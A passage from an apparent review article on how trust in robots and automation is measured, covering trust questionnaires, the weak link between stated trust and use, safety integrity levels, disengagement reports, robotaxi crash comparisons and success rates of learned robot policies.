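The evaluation metrics are even less consistent. About a quarter of the papers use trust-related measurements, in particular the trust value that the model calculates. This value can show how the model behaves, but not whether it is right. Most papers measure how well the robot or the team does the task, usually by comparing the same robot with and without the trust model. Better performance doesn't prove that the trust estimate is accurate. For example, a model that wrongly estimates low trust after every fault might still reduce collisions by making the robot drive more carefully.

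Vinanzi and colleagues found only two papers that compared their own models with others from the literature. This count seems slightly low, because the 101 papers also include one by Guo and Yang that compares their model with two earlier ones. Even so, comparisons are rare, and without shared tests a robot builder can't easily tell which model to choose.

### When the robot decides whom to trust

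In 50 of the papers, the robot estimates how much it should trust a person or another robot. Forty of these cover trust in people and 12 cover trust in other robots, with two covering both. Ten of the 50 also model the other party's trust in the robot.

A robot has no attitude towards anyone, so its "trust" in someone is an estimate of that person's trustworthiness. In *Bias-aware Human Decision Modeling for Human-Robot Teams*, Challa defines it as the chance that the next interaction goes well. Vinanzi and colleagues describe a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot could offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery.

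Seventeen of the 40 papers about people use the person's task performance as an input. Some others use the person's predictability, which helps a robot avoid collisions, and some check from the person's behaviour whether they are the expected user. In one experiment, a robot looking for the right location used a model of a person's knowledge and intentions to work out whether the person was helping or tricking it.

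These scores can be unfair to the people they describe. Suppose the delivery robot calls a nurse for help ten times and she comes six times. A Beta model that started at Beta(1, 1) and weighted both outcomes equally would score her at 7/12, or 0.58, and the robot might start calling a colleague instead. But she may have missed the other four calls because she was with patients. If her manager saw the score, he or she could take it as a judgement of the nurse's work.

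Vinanzi and colleagues recommend telling people when a robot is evaluating them and letting them challenge the result. They also ask whether a car that detects signs of impaired driving should be able to take away manual control. If it could, a false alarm would have much worse consequences than a call to the wrong nurse.

Trust between robots raises fewer problems of this kind. In *Trust Metrics for Task Assignment in Cooperative Teams of Robots*, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022) had robots model their trust in each other for a given task. They tried the system on three humanoid robots, two Peppers and a NAO, as a proof of concept. Other researchers have used trust scores to help groups of robots cope with members whose sensors malfunction.

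A Beta model can also represent one robot's trust in another, but the failure weight has a different meaning. Researchers modeling a nurse's trust estimate the weight from her ratings, whereas a robot's designer chooses it. A heavier weight makes the robot more cautious about giving tasks to a partner that has failed. The designer can check the trust scores against whether the partner completes its next tasks. Researchers can't check an estimate of the nurse's trust as directly, because their only evidence is what she says, what she does and how her body reacts.

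## Whether different measures of trust agree

If all measures of trust agreed, it would hardly matter whether a hospital surveyed its nurses about a delivery robot or counted how often they used it. Researchers can find out whether two measures agree only by using both on the same people, but most studies use only one kind of measure.

### What researchers use

A 2019 review examined 44 articles on trust in automation. In 33 of them (75%), researchers measured trust only by asking people about it. In 18 of the 44 (41%), they used their own method instead of a published, validated scale.

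Research on robots looks similar. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, which found little agreement on definitions, also counted how the 34 articles it reviewed assessed trust. Nine (26.5%) used custom questions, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" Eight (23.5%) combined several kinds of measure, and seven (20.6%) used validated tools.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) covers 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, the unease people can feel about robots and animated characters that look almost human. Researchers relied on self-report alone in 46 of them (87%). The other seven recorded behaviour, but participants interacted with the robot or character in only two of those. In the other five, they imagined a situation or looked at still images.

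A custom question can be a good one, but a hospital can compare its nurses' answers with another hospital's only if both asked the same question. Razin and Feigh think many researchers write their own questionnaires because they can't tell which existing one to choose. Researchers who do pick a published scale often change it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily undo the scale's validation.

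### Different names for the same thing, and the same name for different things

Razin and Feigh compared the best-validated questionnaires and showed which differently named factors correspond. They list researchers who treat trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a form of confidence or even reliance. They argue that the questionnaires nevertheless all capture parts of one underlying psychological model, and that a consensus about that model is emerging.

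Two trust questionnaires can be closely related even when their factors have different names, so it is useful to map the factors to each other. In 2017, for example, Chancey and colleagues adapted Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire to fit Lee and See's theory. They reclassified "perceived reliability" as performance, "perceived understandability" as process and "faith" as purpose.

Total scores from two questionnaires aren't interchangeable just because both fit the same model of trust factors. If one asks mostly about breakdowns and the other mostly about honesty, they may rank the same nurses differently.

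*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the Jian scale and Chancey's scale agree. It reanalysed answers from 129 students who had each taken part in one of four simple flight-simulator experiments. The students watched for faults with the help of an imperfect alarm system and rated their trust in it on both scales. The analysis separated differences between students from changes in the same student's answers over several trials.

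The Jian and Chancey trust scales were only weakly related. The Jian trust items predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, but the distrust items predicted none of them and accounted for most of the mismatch. A single Jian total therefore combines trust items that partly agree with Chancey's scale and distrust items that don't.

In some of the experiments, the choice of scale would have changed the conclusion:

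| What made the work harder | Jian scale | Chancey scale |
|---|---|---|
| Doing three tasks at once instead of two | Trust rose | No clear change |
| A more demanding tracking task, in an experiment on interruptions | No clear change | Trust fell |

A researcher who asked whether busy people trust automation more could have answered yes or no, depending on the scale used. Yamani and colleagues conclude that it is inappropriate to base a study on Lee and See's theory and then measure trust with the Jian scale. Chancey co-wrote the paper, and a weak correlation alone can't establish which scale is better. The alarm system was also much simpler than a robot. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that two scores measure the same thing just because both are called "trust".

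### When one question is enough

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022), from Heriot-Watt University, compared the MDMT, another validated questionnaire called the TAS, and a single question, using a scenario about sorting patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. All three were about equally sensitive to changes in trust. When the breaks in trust were distinct, the single question worked about as well as the long questionnaires.

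This is compatible with what Yamani and colleagues found. Suppose the delivery robot loses an urgent sample, and the nurses' average rating falls from 6 to 3 on a single question and from 5 to 4 on a questionnaire. Both measures show the loss of trust, but a different nurse may score highest on each. A smaller problem, such as the robot arriving slightly late all week, might show up on only one measure.

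A single question about trust is quick enough to ask on a busy hospital ward, but unlike the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), it can't distinguish a change in performance trust from a change in moral trust.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues cut the 12-item Jian scale to three items. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The short version also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, though not necessarily their actual reliance.

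### What happens when researchers pool the results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so its findings are hard to interpret when those studies use scales that disagree. Hancock, Billings and colleagues combined research on what makes people trust robots in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011). The team later extended the approach to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016).

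To combine scores from different scales, researchers usually convert them to a common unit. For example, they may divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. Suppose one study finds that a more reliable delivery robot raises trust by 0.2 of these units on the Jian scale, and another finds a rise of 0.8 on the TPS-HRI. The average is 0.5, but researchers can't tell from the converted scores whether the results differ because of the robots, the people or the questions.

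Differences in how papers define trust add to the difficulty. Razin and Feigh list Hancock and colleagues' paper among those that treat trust as reliance. If a meta-analysis combines questionnaire scores with records of use, its average may not describe either one well.

The 2016 analysis drew 164 comparisons from 30 studies, an average of more than five per study. One study with an unusual scale can therefore supply several comparisons, and may have too much influence unless the analysts correct for this.

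Meta-analyses of trust are still useful. If reliable robots get higher scores on nearly every scale, reliability probably does increase trust. The estimated size of the effect is less dependable. So is a ranking of which factors matter most, because researchers who study a robot's appearance may favour different scales from those who study its failures. If enough studies had used each scale, reporting a separate average for each one would show how much the choice of scale affects the results.

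### Do people who trust a machine more use it more?

Many researchers infer trust from use, which makes sense only if the two are closely related. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, which it defined as any use of automation, including reliance and compliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

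*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the review, found 14 suitable articles and an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and use, although its discussion gives 0.13. At 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in use. If two nurses differed in both, the more trusting one would use the robot more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that trust and use both follow a bell curve.

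The 25 individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) with six participants, so few that the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. Another result in the same paper, also from six people, was −0.16. Patton notes that one of the other articles reported its significant correlation with reliance but left out a non-significant one with compliance, which may have raised the average slightly.

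The relationship is much closer in some tasks. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an imperfect aid. Trust and compliance correlated at 0.59 and 0.67 in the second of two experiments. These figures are far above Patton's average, although Pharmer and colleagues call their correlations relatively low, and even 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained. Participants had only one task and received advice each time, so they may have had few reasons other than trust to accept or reject it.

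Patton also found that people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, and suggests that monitoring may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust. The correlation is consistent with the gaze studies described earlier, but it is an average of only three correlations from two papers, one with 35 participants and one with six.

### When the machine becomes more reliable

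Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose about twice as fast. This comparison uses effect sizes, which are standardised measures of change, because trust ratings and percentages of use have different units.

If the same were true of the delivery robot, a software update that greatly improved the nurses' ratings would increase their use of it only about half as much, so a manager who looked only at the survey would expect too large an increase in use. If the nurses were already using the robot for nearly everything, their use could hardly increase, however much their ratings rose.

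The pattern isn't universal. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged online whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49. An automated aid then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%.

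Holland and colleagues had participants rate their trust in an aid every ten trials. They measured dependence as how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Dependence tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and fall in the group whose aid got worse, while trust stayed about level in both. The changes in dependence were small, and neither trend was significant by itself, although the difference between the two groups was.

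People may have kept their trust ratings steady because they had no good way to know how well the aid was doing. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports a similar experiment in which participants received immediate feedback. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but later changes in reliability affected only performance. Better performance is only indirect evidence of greater dependence. Even so, both experiments give reason to doubt that trust always responds to reliability more strongly than behaviour does.

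### Army aviators and their automation

Ranes and colleagues tested the relationship in people who use automation at work. Seventeen active-duty US Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes on a flight-related simulation. They had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any task to automation whenever they wanted, and the system prompted them to do so if their performance dropped too far. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

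Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the Jian scale. The two questionnaires agreed to some extent, since aviators with a greater general tendency to trust also gave higher Jian scores. But neither significantly predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they followed a prompt.

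The task mattered much more. Across 68 trials, the aviators delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no clear difference, possibly because the aviators considered both good enough.

With only 17 people, the experiment can't rule out a modest relationship between trust and use. A simple correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Ranes and colleagues used more elaborate models that included all four trials, but their statement that the results indicate "no relationships" is still too strong. They could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.15, like Patton's average.

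The aviators filled in the Jian scale after each trial, so the researchers were relating trust to behaviour that had already happened. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI advice, better tests whether trust predicts use, because it relates the trust people report after one decision to whether they accept the AI's advice on the next.

Two behavioural measures can disagree as well. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study, notes that a driver who trusts an automated car will probably leave the automation on and watch the driving less. Using automation improved the aviators' scores but didn't make the work feel easier, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching it. Their time using the automation indicates that they relied on it, but a record of their gaze might have suggested that they distrusted it.

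### Why stated trust and use differ

One explanation is that trust and use are different, as Lee and See's theory implies. Use also depends on factors such as self-confidence. In a warehouse-management experiment, Patton found that people used automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves.

Measures of trust tend to appear more consistent with each other when both are survey questions. In *When To Seek Help*, people rated their trust in a robot and their reliance on it, and each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.63 points more reliance. Some of this agreement may exist only because the same person answered both questions in the same survey. People who have just said they trust the robot may feel inconsistent saying they wouldn't rely on it.

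Noisy measures are a second explanation. Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker, according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of first measure × consistency of second measure)

Suppose a trust questionnaire has a consistency of 0.9 and a short record of robot use has only 0.5. A true correlation of 0.22 would appear as 0.15. For a true correlation of 0.6 to appear as 0.15, both measures would need a consistency of just 0.25. Noise can therefore explain part of the weak relationship, but only severe noise could hide a strong one. Noise may sometimes be that severe, because researchers rarely know how consistent a home-made question or a handful of takeovers is.

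Averages may also hide changes within each person. Patton's correlations compare different people, so they can't show whether one person uses a machine more as their own trust grows. The two relationships can even run in opposite directions, as in this invented example of three nurses:

| Nurse | Trust in week 1 | Samples sent by robot | Trust in week 2 | Samples sent by robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
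| A | 3 | 70% | 4 | 80% |
| B | 4 | 50% | 5 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 30% | 6 | 40% |

Each nurse sends more samples by robot as her trust rises. But nurse A trusts the robot least and uses it most, perhaps because she works alone at night, while nurse C often has a porter to help. Someone who compared only the three nurses' averages would conclude that trust reduces use.

This could explain some of the low correlations between people. It is a less convincing explanation for the results from the aviators, whose trust the researchers measured after every trial, and it can't explain why participants in Holland and colleagues' experiment changed their behaviour while their average trust stayed the same.

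Finally, people can't always act on their trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that some have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. *Whether to trust* (2024) describes others who trust a system but don't use it, for instance because they fear what people will think. It also cites evidence that reliance is stronger when people are free to decide and can compare the machine's recommendation with a human alternative.

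Constraints probably matter a lot on a hospital ward, where staffing and rules affect what a nurse can do. They explain less of the aviators' behaviour, since the aviators could turn on the automation whenever they liked. Workload can still influence people who are formally free to choose. Patton expected workload to affect how closely trust and use are related, but the few studies that varied it had mixed results and reported too few figures to calculate an effect.

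Trust ratings and robot use seem to disagree more because they measure different things and are affected by circumstances than because of noise, although few studies have tested these explanations against each other. A hospital could do so by asking nurses for a quick trust rating before some deliveries and recording whether they then used the robot, whether they had a real choice and how busy they were. If each nurse's use followed her own ratings when she had time and a real choice, but not otherwise, constraints would probably explain the disagreement. If her use didn't follow her ratings even when she had time and a real choice, the hospital would have little reason to substitute one measure for the other.

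Trust can matter even where it doesn't affect use. Patton argues that someone who has to depend on a machine they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, which takes attention away from their other work. A robot's delivery log would look the same for two nurses who send every sample by robot, even if one gets on with her next task while the other keeps phoning the laboratory to ask whether the sample has arrived.

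## Engineers' measures: failure rates, safety levels and operating records

Engineers need to know how often the delivery robot breaks down and whether it stops for people, whether or not the nurses trust it. They work out some of this in advance from data on the robot's parts, and the rest from its logs once it is at work. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot's trustworthiness depends on its context, so it may deserve trust in one corridor but not in the next. Many engineering measures do not take this context into account.

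### Failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the hours of operation. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the same figure turned upside down. Suppose a hospital's ten delivery robots run for 2,000 hours each in a year and break down five times in all:

failure rate = 5 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00025 per hour

MTBF = 1 ÷ 0.00025 = 4,000 hours

If robots have a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 4,000 hours and fail at a constant rate, 63% of them will fail before 4,000 hours. The mean is longer than most of the robots run because a few last much longer. The chance that a robot gets through an eight-hour shift without a failure is e^(−8/4,000), or 99.8%.

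Most breakdowns only leave the robot stuck. A dangerous failure disables a safety function, such as stopping the robot when its laser scanner detects somebody in front. Engineers measure these failures with the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). If a robot breaks down 0.00025 times per hour on average and 2% of the breakdowns disable the stop function, the PFH is 0.00025 × 0.02, or 5 per million hours. If the robot's self-tests detect 90% of those failures and halt it before anyone is at risk, the rate falls to 0.5 per million hours.

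The hospital could never get that last figure from its own records, because five breakdowns are too few to tell whether 2% of breakdowns are dangerous. Manufacturers instead calculate it from tests of individual components and an analysis of how each one can fail.

### What a safety level certifies

Standards sort these probabilities into grades. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Makers of machinery often use the performance levels (PL a to PL e) of ISO 13849 instead. For functions in frequent or constant use, the two scales line up like this:

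| Dangerous failures per million hours | Safety integrity level | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | – | a |
| 3 to 10 | SIL 1 | b |
| 1 to 3 | SIL 1 | c |
| 0.1 to 1 | SIL 2 | d |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | SIL 3 | e |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | SIL 4 | – |

The failure rate of the delivery robot's stop function falls in the range for SIL 1 or PL b without self-tests, and in the range for SIL 2 or PL d with them. To claim either level, the manufacturer must also show that the design tolerates faults and that its engineers specified, wrote and tested the software with enough rigour, because they can't calculate a failure rate for a programming mistake as they can for a worn relay.

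ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, uses these grades to set requirements. The 2011 edition generally required that a robot's safety functions meet PL d and that no single fault could disable them. The current edition, from 2025, sets the requirement for each function separately and has lower requirements for small, slow robots that can't do much harm. Its second part covers the whole installation, including the gripper and the fences. The standard doesn't apply to a delivery robot on a hospital ward, because that isn't an industrial robot.

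Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D. Engineers rate each hazard for how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. A hazard that scores worst on all three gets ASIL D, which requires the most rigorous development. The third rating suits robotaxis poorly because they have no driver to step in.

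In all these schemes the grade belongs to a function and not to the whole machine. A robot with a PL d stop function may still lose a blood sample every day. The grade also doesn't establish that the engineers chose the right function. If the scanner looks along the corridor at shin height, the robot may drive into a tray that sticks out from a bed at waist height, with every component working as specified. (Security has assurance levels of its own, which grade protection against attackers.)

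### Software that fails when nothing is broken

A neural network makes the tray problem much more common. Suppose the delivery robot recognises people with a camera and a network trained on photographs, and it mistakes a patient in a white gown for part of the white wall behind them. The camera and processor are working and the network has carried out its calculations correctly, so a count of broken parts would be zero.

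A failure rate per hour is also much less meaningful here. Relays wear out more or less at random, so it makes sense to divide their failures by hours of use. The network will misread the same image every time, so its failure rate depends on how often such images occur. The rate could be close to zero in a hospital with green walls and alarmingly high in one with white walls.

Duplicating parts, the usual remedy for hardware faults, also helps less. Two scanners seldom break at the same time, but two copies of the same network will both miss the patient, and so will every other robot in the fleet. Retraining the network may correct the error with the white gown but introduce another elsewhere, so it is hard to say how many of the old version's trouble-free hours still count. An inspector also cannot trace the requirement "detect people" to particular lines of code, although the older standards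 rely on such tracing. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any fault.

### Stated conditions and safety cases

One response is to limit a safety claim to stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to work, and test the car there. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend something similar for robots that touch people. They say a safety claim should name the intended users, the task, the environment, the kinds of contact allowed and any training or protective equipment it assumes.

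Pagliarani and colleagues also propose a simple margin for contact force:

margin = 1 − (contact force ÷ permitted force)

If the permitted force for some contact is 100 newtons, a push of 80 newtons leaves a margin of 0.2, and a push of 120 newtons gives a margin of −0.2, which is a violation. The permitted force depends on the person, and they note that contact near a premature baby's head needs separate evidence. Because a robot has to predict its margin before it moves, they want developers to check the predictions too. If a robot predicts that its margin will fall below some value in at most 5% of cases, but the margin falls below that value in 15% of trials, the robot is overconfident. They recommend trials with noise, blocked views and conditions outside the training data.

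Testers can also check a system against a list of skills. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 skills on their list and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations, which shows the value of testing but suggests that any list of skills may be incomplete.

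A safety case combines such results into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The top claim might be that the delivery robot is safe to run on this hospital's wards. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the robot detects people in time to stop, and these are supported by test results, calculations and maintenance plans. The reasoning that links the evidence to the claims is useful because a critic can challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the tests included nobody in a wheelchair.

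UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should cover without prescribing how safe the product has to be. It relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Unlike an ordinary performance figure, such as deliveries per day, each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case. For the claim that a hospital robot stops in time, the indicator might be that it comes within 30 cm of a walking person less than once in 10,000 encounters. If the logs show five such passes in 10,000, the claim looks false even though nobody was hurt, and the hospital or the manufacturer has to fix the robot or revise the argument in the safety case.

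California now requires manufacturers of self-driving vehicles to have a safety case. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains its new rules, no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. Manufacturers must therefore say which standards and methods they used. They submit a description of the safety case and how the evidence supports it, but need not include all the evidence, which can be highly technical and very long. This keeps the regulator's job manageable but also lets the manufacturer choose much of what the regulator sees.

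### Interventions and disengagements

The simplest record of robots at work is the intervention rate, which researchers also use to measure trust. If staff rescue the hospital's robots 12 times in 60 hours, the rate is 0.2 per hour. The rate depends on what the hospital counts. A porter who pushes a linen cart out of the robot's way may not log it, and a robot that waits ten minutes for the corridor to clear adds nothing to the count. The rate also depends on the staff, since a nervous supervisor will intervene more often, even when the robot is working well.

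For self-driving cars, the corresponding event is a disengagement, when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. For years, California required companies to publish their disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) criticized the reports because different teams reported different things, and Claims Journal (2020) noted that the companies themselves questioned the data's value.

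A car's takeover rate can improve even if its driving doesn't. In an invented example, a car needs a takeover every 500 miles in the city centre and every 5,000 miles in the suburbs, and neither figure changes from one year to the next. Its overall rate still improves if it drives a larger share of its miles in the suburbs.

| | City miles | Suburban miles | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
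|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 164 | 610 |
| Year 2, easier routes | 20,000 | 80,000 | 56 | 1,786 |
| Year 3, same routes, narrower reporting rule | 20,000 | 80,000 | 14 | 7,143 |

Moving most of the driving to the suburbs nearly triples the score. In the third year the company reports only takeovers caused by a system failure, here a quarter of the total, so the score quadruples.

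A company's average miles per disengagement can also fall without its software getting worse. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used DMV data to criticise the delivery and robotaxi company Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The averages alone don't show whether the software got worse, Nuro moved to harder streets, or it told its safety drivers to be more careful.

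The figures also did not distinguish well between the leading companies. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service that October, while Waymo later expanded. One accident can't prove that Cruise's cars were worse, but nobody could have predicted from a 5% gap that the two companies would fare so differently.

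California has now given up disengagement reporting, which the DMV says "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because it counted routine and precautionary takeovers. Under the rules the state approved on 28 April 2026, a test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists immobilisations (driverless cars getting stuck), hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Reporting requirements depend on the manufacturer's permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal news site. Some provisions take effect in stages.

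The new measure is closer to safety than the old one, and it no longer penalises companies for having cautious test drivers. But the industry asked for it, and its value depends heavily on how companies interpret "malfunction". If a driver takes the wheel because the network has misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow without signalling a fault, the company may decide there was no malfunction to report. A drop from the old counts to the new ones would not be evidence of progress.

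### Robotaxi crash records

Crashes matter more than takeovers, and Waymo's cars have now driven enough for the company to publish its own comparison of their crash record with that of human drivers. Through June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

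| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |

The intervals here come from an exact Poisson calculation that uses the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures and treats the human rate as known. Waymo shows its own intervals in charts. The first interval is wide because it is based on three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

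The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%. The comparison also depends on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate makes robotaxis look much worse than they are.

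In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, and until June 2025 they had to include even trivial contact. The researchers read the descriptions of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes by Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

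The result depends heavily on their judgement of which incidents to count. They started with 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars and left out 308 as too minor. Had they counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But they would have had to count about 203, more than three times as many as they did, for the two rates to be equal. Since they included doubtful cases, it is hard to believe that they misjudged so many. The federal reporting threshold has since moved closer to the one for police reports. Because so many of the incidents were minor, the number of reported crashes could fall steeply even if the cars drive exactly as before.

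The two comparisons differ most for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes and only 35% fewer crashes overall. Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks for human drivers, which are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues. The 1.27 figure is lower because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, did not weight it towards the busy streets where Waymo drives, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Even against 1.27, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower, so the evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is much stronger than the evidence for how many fewer.

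Some results for individual cities and crash types are less certain. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. In a later, larger dataset, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than the human benchmark. Its advantage is smallest where another driver may be at fault. It had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

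Empty cars explain part of the advantage. In 31 of the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was empty, so nobody inside could be injured. Waymo replies that an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is on board, show a similar reduction.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for estimating whether replacing the average driver with a Waymo would reduce crashes, but it can't show that the car drives as well as an attentive person could. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a system "safe". Waymo also pools crash data from every version of its software, so the record reflects the average of past versions more than the current one. The company uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then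 uses the crash record to check that decision afterwards.

None of this applies to other robotaxis, because no other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares kinds of crash, which requires no mileage data, and covers every company that files federal reports. This comparison can show, for instance, that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of the total, but not whether a company has too many crashes overall.

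### Success rates of learned robot policies

Robots that fold laundry or clear tables increasingly run on learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. These robots have no long operating record, so researchers report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task. Papers commonly use only 10 or 20 trials per task, because someone has to reset the objects and watch the robot each time.

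| Result | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |

If a new policy succeeds in eight of ten trials and an old one in six, the two may still be equally good. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real-world trials per task for each policy, in random order, without telling the robot's operators which policy was in control. Its researchers warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

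The percentage also depends on choices that headlines leave out, such as whether the objects were in the training data, whether a robot that drops a cup may try again, and whether half-finished tasks earn partial credit. Longer jobs lower the percentage too, since a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time. Some developers have begun to report speed and endurance as well. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported successes per hour for its π*0.6 policy and used it to make espresso for hours at a stretch.

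A success rate can't replace a safety level. A robot that does 30 tasks an hour with 99% success fails about once every three hours, while a PL d stop function fails dangerously at most once in a million hours. Most of the robot's failures are crumpled shirts, but the success rate counts a crumpled shirt the same as a blow to someone's face. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and that researchers should report rare and extreme behaviour separately. A lunge that happens once in every 200 trials has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a set of 20.

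## Composite trust scores built from hardware, software, AI and suppliers

A composite trust score combines measurements of a robot's different parts into a single number that can be compared with other robots' scores. Without one, a hospital buying a delivery robot could ask for its breakdown rate, its success rate and the safety level of its stop function, but would have to compare each of these separately. The hospital would also learn little from them about whether an attacker could take over the robot.

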